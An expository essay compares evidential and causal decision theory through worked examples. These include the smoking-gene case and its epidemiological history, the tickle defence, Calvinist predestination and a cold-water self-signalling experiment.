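# Should a choice follow what it reveals about you or what it causes? Evidential and causal decision theory, confidence and chance

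## Confidence, chance and two ways to value an act

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when she is unsure what will result from her choice. In most versions, she lists the possible outcomes of an act, assigns each a number for how good it would be, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act, and adds up the products. The sum is the act's expected utility, and she should perform the act with the highest expected utility. But "the probability of that outcome if she performs the act" is ambiguous, because an act can make an outcome more probable by helping to cause it, or can be a sign of the outcome because of what it reveals about her, without affecting what happens.

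Evidentialists, who hold evidential decision theory, think she should weigh the sign and do whatever she would be most pleased to learn she was going to do. Causalists, who hold causal decision theory, think only the act's effect on the chances of the outcomes should count. Evidentialists and causalists give the same advice for most ordinary decisions. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz reports that philosophers have argued over the most famous exception for more than fifty years and are not close to a consensus.

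### Credence and chance

The word "probability" can mean either credence or chance, and this dispute requires distinguishing them. David Lewis, an American philosopher who defended causal decision theory, did so in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, from 0 to 1. A chance is the objective probability of an event, whatever anyone believes about it. A tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year, and it would have that chance even if nobody had ever heard of tritium. Lewis also distinguished chance from frequency. A coin with an even chance of heads on every toss may still land heads seven times in eleven.

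People can have credences about chances. In one of Lewis's examples, someone is 27% confident that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Since a person who is sure of a chance should normally match her credence to it, his credence in heads should be the average of the three chances, weighted by his confidence in each, which comes to 62%. This is his confidence that the coin will land heads, not his estimate of the coin's actual chance, which he is certain is 50%, 35% or 80%.

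A simpler coin shows how a credence can change while the chance stays the same. Suppose that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, the same on every toss, and that you find the two equally credible. Your credence that the first toss will land heads is then 0.5. If it does, your credence in the 0.8 bias should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, because heads is four times as probable with that bias as with the 0.2 bias. Your credence that the second toss will land heads is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The first toss gives you evidence about the second but doesn't change the coin's chance of heads, which is still 0.8 or 0.2, whichever it was before.

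Chances can change too, but only when something in the world changes. Lewis imagines someone walking through a labyrinth, tossing a coin at each fork. At 11:00 she has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 she has strayed into a bad region and the chance is 26%. At 11:45, after some lucky turns, it is 78%. The chance changed because her position did, and it would have changed even if she had been walking with her eyes shut.

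The figure of 0.68 is also a conditional credence, the credence you have in one proposition on the assumption that another is true. It equals your credence that both are true divided by your credence in the one assumed. Before any toss, your credence in two heads running is half of 0.64 plus half of 0.04, which is 0.34. Dividing this by 0.5, your credence in a first head, gives 0.68. You could therefore have worked out in advance how a first head would change your credence in a second. The calculation does not depend on the order of the tosses. Your credence that the first toss landed heads, given that the second did, is also 0.68, even though the second toss does not influence the first.

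### Watching a needle and pushing it

If you see a barometer's needle fall, you should become more confident that a storm is coming. A drop in air pressure causes both, so they tend to occur together although neither causes the other. If you push the needle down with your finger, it ends up in the same place, but you shouldn't become more confident of a storm, because the needle's position no longer depends on the air pressure.

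One fact screens off a second from a third when knowing the first makes the second useless as evidence about the third. Here the pressure screens off the needle from the storm, because someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more from the needle about whether a storm is coming.

Evidentialists can distinguish the two cases because they ask what an act is evidence for. Pushing the needle down is not evidence of a storm, even if the needle's being down is. The two theories can disagree only when the act itself is a symptom. If only people whose knees ache in low pressure ever felt like pushing needles, a push would be evidence of a storm, and a causalist and an evidentialist might advise the person differently.

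Bradley (2025), in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, retells Robert Nozick's early example of an act that is a symptom. A woman does not know which of two men was her father. If it was Professor S, she has inherited a disease that will kill her young. If it was Mr T, she will live a long time. People with the disease tend to go into academic work. She has to choose between becoming an academic and becoming an athlete, and she would prefer being an academic whether or not she is ill. Her choice of career cannot change who her father was, and if she knew whether she had the disease, her career would give no further evidence about her lifespan. But she does not know, so finding herself headed for a university post would be unwelcome news. Bradley thinks it seems obvious that she should become an academic anyway, but an evidentialist calculation could favour athletics, depending on the figures.

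An agent's type, which matters in many of these cases, is a fixed fact about her that her act may reveal but does not change. Examples include the woman's parentage, a gene, a character or a way of deciding.

People suppose things in two ways, which parallel the contrast between watching and pushing. Schwarz asks his readers to suppose that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If they take this as a hypothesis about what actually happened, they will hold on to their knowledge that Hitler never used such a weapon and conclude that something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If they ask instead what would have happened had the German programme succeeded, they will probably conclude that he would have used it. Grammarians call the first kind of supposing indicative and the second subjunctive. Conditional credence captures the indicative kind. No simple formula derives the subjunctive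 kind from a person's credences in the two propositions, because the answer generally depends on the laws of nature and many particular facts. Causalists still need the subjunctive kind, so the lack of a simple formula is a real drawback of their view.

### Whether to study

An ordinary decision shows what both camps are trying to get right. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that she is going to either pass or fail. Studying would waste an evening in either case, so she concludes that she should go out.

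She is misusing dominance, a good principle on which an act should be preferred if it does better in every state of the world that the choice cannot influence. Her choice can influence whether she passes, so the principle doesn't allow her to treat passing as fixed. Schwarz gives each outcome a number for how good it is and a credence for how likely she thinks it is if she performs the act.

| | She passes | She fails |
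|---|---|---|
| Study | value 1, credence 0.9 | value −8, credence 0.1 |
| Go out | value 5, credence 0.2 | value −2, credence 0.8 |

Studying scores 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1, which is 0.1. Going out scores 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8, which is −0.6. She should study, though the margin is small.

That calculation used credences conditional on the act, so it is an evidentialist's calculation. To see what a causalist would do, it helps to bring the chances in explicitly. Let a chance hypothesis, *ch*, say how probable each outcome objectively is for each of the acts open to her. If she knew which hypothesis was true, she could value an act *A* by averaging over its outcomes, with the chances as weights. Bradley writes that average as *D*:

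$$D(A, ch) = \sum_i \text{value}(C_i)\cdot ch(C_i \text{ given } A)$$

where the *C*s are the possible outcomes. Usually she does not know which hypothesis is true, and has to average again, this time over the hypotheses. The evidentialist averages with her credences conditional on the act. This gives the act's news value, *V*:

$$V(A) = \sum_{ch} Cr(ch \text{ given } A)\cdot D(A, ch)$$

The causalist averages with the credences she has already, before she supposes anything about what she will do. This gives the act's causal expected utility, *U*:

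$$U(A) = \sum_{ch} Cr(ch)\cdot D(A, ch)$$

The formulas differ only in the words "given *A*". Both include *D*, so both fully count an act's effect on the chances of good outcomes. Only *V* also lets the act change one's credence about which chances hold. If the act is evidence about the agent's type, and the type affects the chances, that evidence therefore affects *V* but not *U*.

The student is sure that her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she goes out. She gives credence 1 to a single chance hypothesis, so her act can't be evidence for one hypothesis over another, and *U* and *V* are both 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for going out. They would also be equal if she were unsure how hard the exam was, because the examiners have already set it and her decision to study tells her nothing about what they put in it. In most decisions, the act likewise gives no evidence about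 which chance hypothesis is true, so *U* and *V* are equal.

### Where the two rules part

In another version of the example, every figure in the table stays the same, but the exam is an aptitude test on which studying doesn't help. People with the aptitude are certain to pass, and people without it are certain to fail. But people with the aptitude also tend to be studious, so the student is 90% confident that she has it if she studies and only 20% confident if she goes out. Before she decides, she thinks she is equally likely to do either, so her credence that she has the aptitude is 0.55.

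The evidentialist's sums do not change. Studying still has a news value of 0.1 and going out has −0.6, because *V* depends on the conditional credences and not on where they come from. The causalist's sums do change, because there are now two chance hypotheses, one on which she passes whatever she does and one on which she fails whatever she does, with credences of 0.55 and 0.45. Studying gets 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 8, which is −3.05, and going out gets 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 2, which is 1.85, so the causalist tells her to go out. The bad argument for going out has become a good one by causalist standards, since her choice now cannot influence whether she passes.

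An evidentialist would also accept a dominance argument, provided that learning what the student does would not change anyone's credence in the states. The states would then be independent of the acts in a different sense, and Schwarz locates the disagreement in this difference. Each camp thinks the other has repeated the student's mistake, either by treating as fixed something that varies with the act or by treating as variable something that is fixed.

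The causalist can accept that the student's act is evidence. Once the student has gone out for the evening, she should be less confident that she has the aptitude, and she would be foolish to bet on passing at the old odds. Stalnaker (1980) made this point about a case of the same kind, writing that someone who had chosen differently could have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". On this view the evidence is good, but she gets it only by acting, which is too late for it to be a reason to act.

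Schwarz lists several advantages of evidentialism, which so far has looked like a blunder. It relies on conditional credence, which is just one credence divided by another, whereas philosophers have never agreed about what causal influence is. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. The evidentialist also has more freedom in how to divide up the possibilities. The student could use passing and failing, or much finer states, and *V* would come out the same as long as each act together with each state settled everything she cared about. A causalist who uses unconditional credences has to know first which states lie outside her influence. A causalist also has to say that it is sometimes rational to choose a less desirable act over a more desirable one, and it is odd to recommend an act that one would be sorry to learn one was going to perform.

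Causalists reply that desirability, in the sense of good news, was never the point of acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory contrasts efficacious acts, which do some good, with auspicious acts, which are signs of good. An act is usually both, but when the two conflict, causalists say a person should prefer the efficacious act. To me this seems more like a statement of the view than an argument for it.

 

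Evidentialists hear it the same way, and the debate has therefore gone mostly by way of cases.

In the chance form of the two rules, both camps can share *D* only if the chance of an outcome given an act measures how far the act would bring the outcome about. This assumption fails if chances are just frequencies. In the aptitude test, 90% of the people who study may well pass, but treating that figure as the chance of passing given study would build the correlation into *D* itself. Bradley argues that evidentialists and causalists alike should reject such readings of chance. If they do, they can disagree only when the agent is unsure which chances she faces. Nozick's would-be academic is unsure in this way. Whether she has the illness is already settled, so her career makes no difference to her lifespan on either chance hypothesis, and the two are linked only in her credences.

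### Jeffrey's rule and its causal rivals

The evidentialist rule came first, in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Lewis called the book simple, elegant and powerful in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), where he set out to replace its central rule. Jeffrey's theory did not mention causes. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted, made people doubt that a decision theory could do without them after Nozick published it in 1969. Jeffrey took the difficulty seriously. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he wrote that it arises where people see their acts as mere symptoms of conditions that they would promote or prevent if they could, and he looked for an answer in how their probability judgments change.

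Stalnaker's remark about betting odds comes from a 1972 letter to Lewis, which also contains the first causal formula. Stalnaker proposed replacing the credence in a state given an act with the credence in the conditional "if I were to do this, that would be so". For the student taking the aptitude test, the credence that she would pass if she were to study is her credence that she has the aptitude. Gibbard and Harper worked out the proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978, and labelled the two expected utilities *V* and *U*.

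Using conditionals to calculate expected utility causes problems when outcomes are a matter of chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you take it, you will lose either $99 or $100. But suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "if I took it, I would lose $99" and "if I took it, I would lose $100" are both false. You should give each a credence of zero, so the bet's expected utility is zero and the formula permits you to take it.

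Lewis avoided this by using dependency hypotheses, complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. The agent works out how good the act would be under each hypothesis, then averages these values, weighted by her unconditional credences in the hypotheses. Gallow reads each hypothesis as a list of what the chances would be if she performed each act. On this reading, the chance form of *U* above is in effect Lewis's rule. A hypothesis need only specify that heads would have a chance of one half, not how the coin would land.

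Brian Skyrms, working at about the same time, reached nearly the same formula in a different way. His hypotheses describe the factors outside the agent's influence that causally affect the outcome of her act. Howard Sobel and James Joyce went further than Lewis by allowing that there may be no fact even about what the chances would be. For each way the world might be, they distribute the agent's credence in it over the ways things might go if she performed the act. Armendt counts four early versions of the theory, those of Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel, and finds them similar in spirit, with differences that matter to philosophers. Lewis thought they had more in common than was apparent. Gallow shows that the formulas of Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce give an act the same value if the chances would be determinate and the agent has no special information about the future.

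More recent interventionist versions of causal decision theory come closest to the example of the finger on the barometer. Their proponents hold fixed every variable except the agent's choice and whatever it influences, and ask what would follow. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that causalists should stop talking about causes and speak only of what would happen if one performed each act. Gallow replies that nearly all of the theory's founders already did this.

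## A gene that causes both smoking and cancer

One of the best-known examples of an act that is only a symptom began as a medical hypothesis. By the 1950s, doctors knew that smokers got lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, and the *British Medical Journal* had called for the public to be warned. R. A. Fisher, a British geneticist who had founded much of modern statistics, thought this was premature. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a pair of letters to the journal, Fisher (1957) offered two other explanations for the link. The early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke. Or a person's genes might influence both whether he smokes and whether he gets lung cancer, with neither causing the other. If the genetic explanation were right, smoking would be a sign of cancer in the way a falling barometer is a sign of a storm, and giving up cigarettes would not protect anyone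 from the disease.

### How the hypothesis failed

Fisher looked for evidence in twins. Identical twins have the same genes and fraternal twins do not, so if genes influence smoking, identical twins should have more similar habits. The German geneticist von Verschuer sent him records of adult male twins that fitted this prediction. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported that 12 of 51 identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. An anonymous writer in the *New Scientist* replied that identical twins might copy each other. In *Cancer and Smoking*, Fisher (1958) answered with records of female twins, including 27 identical pairs separated at birth or soon after. Only 4 of those pairs differed in their smoking, compared with 5 of the 26 identical pairs who had grown up together.

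This was reasonable evidence that genes influence smoking, but Fisher's explanation also required the same genes to cause lung cancer, and both effects had to be strong. In 1959, *Smoking and lung cancer*, by Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, showed how strong they had to be. Suppose smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but smoke is harmless and a hormone that smokers tend to produce causes the cancer. Then the hormone must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

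The same goes for a gene. Let *p* be the share of smokers who have it and *q* the share of non-smokers. Let *r* be the risk of cancer with the gene and *s* the risk without it. If smoking does nothing, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is

$$\frac{s + p\,(r-s)}{s + q\,(r-s)}$$

If people without the gene never get cancer, *s* is zero and the ratio is *p*/*q*. Any risk they do have adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, which brings the ratio closer to 1, so the ratio can't exceed *p*/*q*. It also can't exceed *r*/*s*, because the top is at most *r* and the bottom is at least *s*. A gene that explained a ninefold difference would therefore have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, and no more than one non-smoker in nine could have it. Nothing in Fisher's twin data suggested such a gene. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits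 this argument with putting an end to the hypothesis.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* instead points to timing as the evidence against the genetic explanation. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, after smoking became widespread, and a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher had already conceded that genes could not explain the rise, but he denied that smoking could either, since lung cancer was increasing faster in men while most of the new smokers were women. Burch (1977) made a similar objection two decades later in *The Biology of Cancer*, arguing that the recorded rises in the two sexes had happened at about the same time, although women began smoking some thirty years after men. Even if Fisher and Burch were right about the dates, this would count against smoking as the cause of the rise without supporting the genetic explanation.

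A more direct test is to compare identical twins when one smokes and the other never has. The two have the same genes, so if Fisher was right, the smoker should be no more likely to get lung cancer. According to *Cigarette Smoking As a Cause of Lung Cancer and Coronary Heart Disease*, the first such studies found only small differences in mortality. The test needed very large numbers of twins. *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, a later paper by Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues, used records of 115,407 twins from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, followed for a median of 28.5 years. In 3,274 of the identical pairs, one twin had smoked and the other had not. In 40 of these pairs, one twin got lung cancer, and in 35 of the 40 it was the smoker. If Fisher was right, it should have been about 20. The researchers estimated the smoker's risk at 5.4 times the other twin's, with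 a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 14.0. They also found that genes do affect who gets lung cancer, as Fisher had thought.

Geneticists have since found something that looks a little like Fisher's gene. Variants in a region of chromosome 15 containing *CHRNA5* and *CHRNA3*, two genes for receptors that respond to nicotine, are associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. In *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011) compared 4,343 lung cancer patients with 1,479 healthy people. Each copy of a risk variant was associated with about one extra cigarette a day among the patients, and with about 1.4 times the odds of lung cancer. Wang and colleagues calculated that the extra smoking was enough to account for the extra cancer. They found no sign that the variants affected whether people started smoking.

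They also pooled six studies of people who had never smoked. Fisher's gene should raise these people's risk of lung cancer as much as anyone else's, but the variants made no clear difference to it (an odds ratio of 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.28). This does not rule out a small direct effect. *Role of Nicotine Dependence on the Relationship between Variants in the Nicotinic Receptor Genes and Risk of Lung Adenocarcinoma* attributes only about 15% of the link with one type of lung cancer to nicotine dependence. But a factor of 1.4 is much too small to produce the difference in lung cancer risk between smokers and non-smokers, however the variants work.

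### If Fisher had been right

Philosophers suppose for the sake of argument that a gene makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. The person deciding whether to smoke knows all this.

Suppose the chance of cancer is 0.5 for people with the gene and 0.05 for people without it, whether or not they smoke. A woman values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. She doesn't know whether she has the gene, but her credence that she has it is 0.8 on the assumption that she smokes and 0.2 on the assumption that she abstains.

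The evidentialist first works out how confident she should be of getting cancer, given each act. For smoking, this is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.41. For abstaining, it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.14. The news values are then

$$V(\text{smoke}) = 10 - 100 \times 0.41 = -31$$

$$V(\text{abstain}) = 0 - 100 \times 0.14 = -14$$

and the evidentialist tells her to abstain. The causalist uses her present credence in the gene. If this is *g*, her credence that she will get cancer is 0.05 + 0.45*g*, and

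$$U(\text{smoke}) = 10 - 100\,(0.05 + 0.45g)$$

$$U(\text{abstain}) = 0 - 100\,(0.05 + 0.45g)$$

The bracket is the same in both lines, so smoking is better by 10 whatever *g* is. If she thinks she is as likely to smoke as not, *g* is 0.5, which gives −17.5 for smoking and −27.5 for not smoking.

Her chance of cancer is either 0.5 or 0.05, and nothing she does will change it. Smoking would only make her more confident that it is 0.5. The evidentialist's calculation counts this change in confidence against smoking. Her credence that she has the gene is 0.6 higher if she smokes than if she doesn't, the gene adds 0.45 to her chance of cancer, and cancer would lower her utility by 100, so the calculation subtracts 0.6 × 0.45 × 100 = 27 from the value of smoking. An evidentialist would endorse her smoking only if she valued it at more than 27.

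Most people think this advice is wrong. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls it irrational without arguing the point, and many evidentialists would rather show that their theory doesn't give this advice than defend it. One reason to reject the advice is that by abstaining she gives up something she enjoys without changing her chance of getting cancer. Lewis called this kind of behaviour "managing the news".

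Another reason is that learning whether she has the gene would change the evidentialist's advice, whatever the answer. Suppose a laboratory has tested her for the gene and sent her the result in a sealed envelope. If she opens it and learns that she has the gene, smoking has a news value of −40 and abstaining −50. If she learns that she doesn't have it, the values are 5 and −5. She can therefore work out, before opening the envelope, that an evidentialist would tell her to smoke whichever result she read. Yet until she opens it, the evidentialist tells her to abstain. She also knows that a friend who had seen the result and wished her well would tell her to smoke.

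Nozick's example of the woman choosing between an academic and an athletic career has the same structure, and it shows how much the evidentialist's advice depends on the figures. Suppose she values a long life at 100 more than a short one, and an academic life at 10 more than an athletic one. Suppose also that she is 60% confident that she has the fatal disease on the assumption that she becomes an academic, and 40% confident on the assumption that she becomes an athlete. For an evidentialist, this difference in confidence lowers the expected value of the academic career by 20, which is more than the 10 she gains from preferring academic life, so the evidentialist would advise athletics. If the two credences are 53% and 47%, the reduction is only 6, and the evidentialist would advise the academic career. Bradley points out in *Chance as a Guide to Life* that the causalist's objection requires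 only one set of figures for which evidentialism recommends athletics, whether or not those figures are typical.

### The tickle defence

Evidentialists can reasonably reply that the woman would know more about herself than the example allows. The American philosopher Ellery Eells gave the best-known version of this reply in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. Philosophers call it the tickle defence, after the "tickle", or urge to smoke, that a person with the gene might feel.

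The defence begins with the question of how a gene could make someone choose to smoke. If it simply made her hand reach for the packet, she wouldn't be making a decision, and decision theory wouldn't apply. The gene has to work through something that affects her decision, most plausibly an urge to smoke, which she can notice before she decides. When she notices the urge, she should become more confident that she has the gene, which is bad news. But if the gene influences smoking only through the urge, then among people who feel the same urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who don't. The urge screens off the act from the gene, so once she knows she has the urge, abstaining gives her no evidence that she lacks the gene.

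An imaginary survey of 4,000 people shows how this can be true even though 80% of smokers have the gene and only 20% of abstainers do. Half of the 4,000 have the gene. Of those, 90% feel the urge, compared with 10% of those without the gene. With or without the gene, 87.5% of people who feel the urge smoke, and so do 12.5% of people who don't feel it.

| | Smokers | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 1,750, of whom 1,575 (90%) have the gene | 250, of whom 225 (90%) have the gene |
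| Do not feel it | 250, of whom 25 (10%) have the gene | 1,750, of whom 175 (10%) have the gene |
| Everyone | 2,000, of whom 1,600 (80%) have the gene | 2,000, of whom 400 (20%) have the gene |

A woman who feels the urge belongs in the top row, where smokers and abstainers are equally likely to have the gene. Smoking is therefore not evidence of the gene for her, although it is strong evidence for someone who sees only the bottom row. Her credence that she has the gene should be 0.9 whatever she does, so her credence that she will get cancer should be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.455. Smoking now has a news value of 10 − 45.5, or −35.5, and abstaining has −45.5. The causalist gets the same figures, because the woman's credence in the gene is 0.9 before she supposes anything about her choice. According to both theories, she should smoke. Noticing the urge is bad news, but she can't change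 that by abstaining.

In his 1982 argument, Eells also assumed that the gene screens off smoking from cancer, a structure philosophers of science call a conjunctive fork. The assumption is true in the smoking example, where the chance of cancer depends only on the gene, but a common cause need not screen off its effects from each other. If the gene didn't, smoking could still be a sign of cancer for someone who had settled how confident she was that she had the gene. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, therefore defended evidentialism without this assumption. They argued that the defence depends on how rational people deliberate, not on any particular view of causality.

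Nozick's would-be academic may already have noticed her equivalent of the urge to smoke, since in the example she prefers academic life whether or not she is ill. If the disease leads people into academia by giving them this preference, then her preference is already evidence that she has the disease, and taking the post will add no further evidence.

### People who do not know their own motives

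The defence depends on her noticing the urge, and people are often wrong about why they want things. The gene might make cigarettes look sophisticated to her, or make her unusually open to the company of smokers, without causing anything she would recognise as a craving. If so, her credences are still 0.8 and 0.2, the news values are still −31 and −14, and the evidentialist still tells her to abstain.

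Lewis raised this objection in 1981. He accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. A woman who doesn't understand her own motives still has to decide whether to smoke. An evidentialist would give her worse advice than they would give someone with more insight, while a causalist's advice wouldn't depend on how well she knows herself.

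An evidentialist can reply that she can't use either theory without knowing something about what she wants, because the calculation needs a number for how much she values smoking. If the gene works by raising this number, then she has the evidence when she does the calculation, even if she never feels a craving. This reply is partly right, but wanting something is different from believing that one wants it. She could act on her desires without having formed any view about how strong they are, as people do all the time. Even if she knows that smoking is worth 10 to her, she may not realise that it is worth 2 to most people without the gene.

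The gene could also affect what people do once they feel the urge. Suppose it weakens their willpower as well as making them want to smoke. Among people with equally strong urges, those with the gene will give in more often, so resisting is still evidence that a person lacks the gene, even if she knows exactly how strong her urge is. The same problem arises if the gene affects how carefully people reason about the decision, or which decision theory they find convincing. In these cases, knowing her desires doesn't stop an agent's choice from being evidence about the gene. Eells later developed a version of the defence that follows how her inclination changes as she deliberates.

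Evidential decision theory can still recommend smoking if the urge removes only part of the evidence that smoking gives for the gene. With these figures, smoking has the higher news value as long as her credence in the gene given smoking exceeds her credence given abstaining by less than 10/45, or about 0.22. If the gene has a small effect on her willpower, the two credences might be 0.92 and 0.80. The bad news would then lower the news value of smoking by 5.4, and she should still smoke. If they were 0.95 and 0.70, it would lower it by 11.25, and she should abstain. So both theories will often give the causalist's advice to a person who understands her own motives fairly well, but this isn't guaranteed, and a slightly weaker taste for cigarettes can change what the evidential theory recommends.

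Too much self-knowledge causes a different problem. If she knows her beliefs, her desires and the rule she uses to choose, and is certain that she will apply the rule correctly, she can predict that she will smoke. Her credence that she will abstain is then zero, so her credences conditional on abstaining are undefined, because calculating them would require dividing by zero. As a result, she can't compare the news values of her two options. The defence works best for someone who knows what she wants but is still a little unsure what she will do.

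### Whose statistics she should use

In the original example, her conditional credences of 0.8 and 0.2 seem to come from a survey of smokers and abstainers. But her conditional credences should be her own and take account of everything she knows, including that she has heard of the gene and is thinking about it now. The 80% figure describes a group of people, most of whom have presumably never heard of the gene and didn't choose to smoke after thinking about decision theory.

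Suppose that researchers tell a new group of people about the gene. Everyone in the group enjoys smoking equally, and they all reason in the same way to the same decision. Whether they all smoke or all abstain, their choice will be no evidence of who has the gene, because people with and without it will have acted alike. If they all abstain, there also won't be any smokers to take a statistic from. Among people like these, an act can be a sign of the gene only if the gene still affects what they do after they have learned about it and thought the decision through. The original survey doesn't show whether it would.

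This helps the evidentialist, but she has to be careful about how she corrects the statistic. Epidemiologists deal with a common cause like this gene by looking separately at people who have it and people who don't. Within each group, the link between smoking and cancer disappears. Vassend thinks sophisticated evidentialists in effect do the same. On his account, the tickle defence holds fixed a variable on the causal path from the gene to smoking. He gives a similar account of Jeffrey's later idea that an act should be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best when you suppose you have decided on it.

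The woman can hold the urge fixed because she knows she has it. She doesn't know whether she has the gene, so she can only average each act's value with it and without it. If she weights these values by her conditional credences, she gets −31 and −14 again. If she weights them by her present credence of 0.5, she prefers to smoke, but she is then using the causalist's formula. An evidentialist can therefore correct for something she has noticed about herself, but she would have to adopt causal decision theory to correct in this way for a gene she only suspects.

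She also needs a reason to think that the survey doesn't apply to her, and the best reason seems to be causal. She sets aside the bottom row of the table because she believes that the gene affects smoking only through the urge. Evidentialists can use beliefs about causes as evidence, like any other beliefs, so this doesn't contradict their theory. But it makes the theory somewhat less appealing, because it was supposed to do without causes. Vassend goes further and argues that if evidentialists and causalists can both justify their probabilities however they like, the two theories no longer differ.

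Vassend accepts that sophisticated evidentialism can handle the smoking gene. His own argument against it concerns a kind of decision with no gene, predictor or other strange correlation, in which it is clearly best to perform an act that will not influence the outcome the agent wants. He argues that evidentialists cannot represent such a decision properly, because their theory never ranks an act best if the agent doesn't think it will influence the outcome, and that conditioning on confounders doesn't help. An obvious reply is that decision theory covers only what to do with one's credences, and how to arrive at them is a matter for other theories. Vassend anticipates this reply and answers that in many real situations people don't have precise probabilities and decide by drawing inferences about causes, so a complete theory of rational action should explain why those inferences are good.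 Someone who wants a decision theory only to rank acts, given a person's credences, has less reason to accept this answer.

An evidentialist can't use the urge or doubts about the survey to justify smoking if the correlation holds among people who know about it. A commenter on *The Smoking Lesion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an extreme version in which a lesion takes the place of the gene. Everyone who has ever smoked had the lesion and got cancer, and nobody who abstained had it, even among people who knew about the lesion when they decided. The commenter thought that one shouldn't smoke in this case. Another commenter replied that people with the lesion must then find smoking irresistible, so they have no decision to make. This doesn't follow, because a person could deliberate for days, feel no compulsion, and still do what everyone else with the lesion had done.

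If the chances are the same as in the earlier example, but her credence in the lesion is 1 given smoking and 0 given abstaining, smoking has a news value of −40 and abstaining has a news value of −5. The causalist still tells her to smoke, because smoking is better by 10 whether or not she has the lesion, though if she smokes she should expect to find that she has it. An evidentialist has to tell her to abstain, and this time cannot say that she has overlooked something about herself.

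## Enduring cold water as a sign of a healthy heart

Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save, and that nothing a person did could change the decision. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that this doctrine left ordinary believers desperate to know whether they were among the chosen. Their pastors advised them to work hard in a worldly calling and to take a disciplined life as a sign of being chosen. Good works could ease a believer's doubts about salvation without earning it. Like the gene in the smoking example, God's decree produces both the conduct and the outcome.

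Historians dispute how much of this happened. Some think Weber exaggerated the anxiety, since many Calvinist preachers taught that believers could be sure of salvation through faith. Others point out that commerce was thriving in Catholic cities well before the Reformation. Weber also relied heavily on what pastors wrote, which is better evidence of the advice believers got than of why they worked. A merchant who works hard usually gets richer whether or not God has chosen him, so his work alone doesn't show that he wanted a sign. It is easier to tell whether people choose an act for what it reveals when the act does nothing useful.

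### The cold-water test

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports an experiment of this kind with 38 undergraduates. Each student put a forearm into a chest of circulating cold water and kept it there until the pain became intolerable. The students then heard a story that some people are born with a heart condition that shortens their lives, and that doctors can detect it by seeing how exercise affects a person's tolerance of cold. Half heard that exercise raises tolerance in people with healthy hearts and lowers it in people with the condition. The other half heard the reverse. All the students then exercised hard for about a minute and put their arms back in the water.

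Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, add that the experiment took place at a medical facility and that the students saw charts of how long people with each type of heart lived. Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of a long life. Those who had heard that healthy hearts increase tolerance tended to keep their arms in longer than before, and those who had heard the opposite tended to take them out sooner. Nobody can change an inborn heart condition by holding an arm in cold water, and nothing in the story suggested otherwise.

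Telling the two groups opposite stories controlled for the effects of exercise and of having already done the test once. Either might make cold water easier or harder to bear, but it would do so for both groups. The groups differed only in what they had heard, so the story must have caused the difference in their results.

One group had to put up with extra pain to get the good sign, while the other only had to stop sooner, which most people would be glad to do anyway. So only the first group made the kind of sacrifice that evidentialists and causalists argue about, although both groups were distorting what they took to be a medical test.

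It is less clear that the students wanted the good news for themselves. They may have wanted to look healthy to the experimenter. Prelec and Bodner (2003) admit in *Self-signaling and self-control* that an audience often strengthens this sort of motive in everyday life, though they think some of it remains when nobody is watching. Or the students may have assumed that their hearts were fine and felt more or less pain because they expected to. Expectation can't be the whole explanation, because some said afterwards that they had tried to change the result.

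### Not noticing one's own effort

Most of the students denied having tried to produce the sign of a healthy heart. According to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, a significant minority admitted trying, and these students were pessimistic about their hearts even though they had produced the sign.

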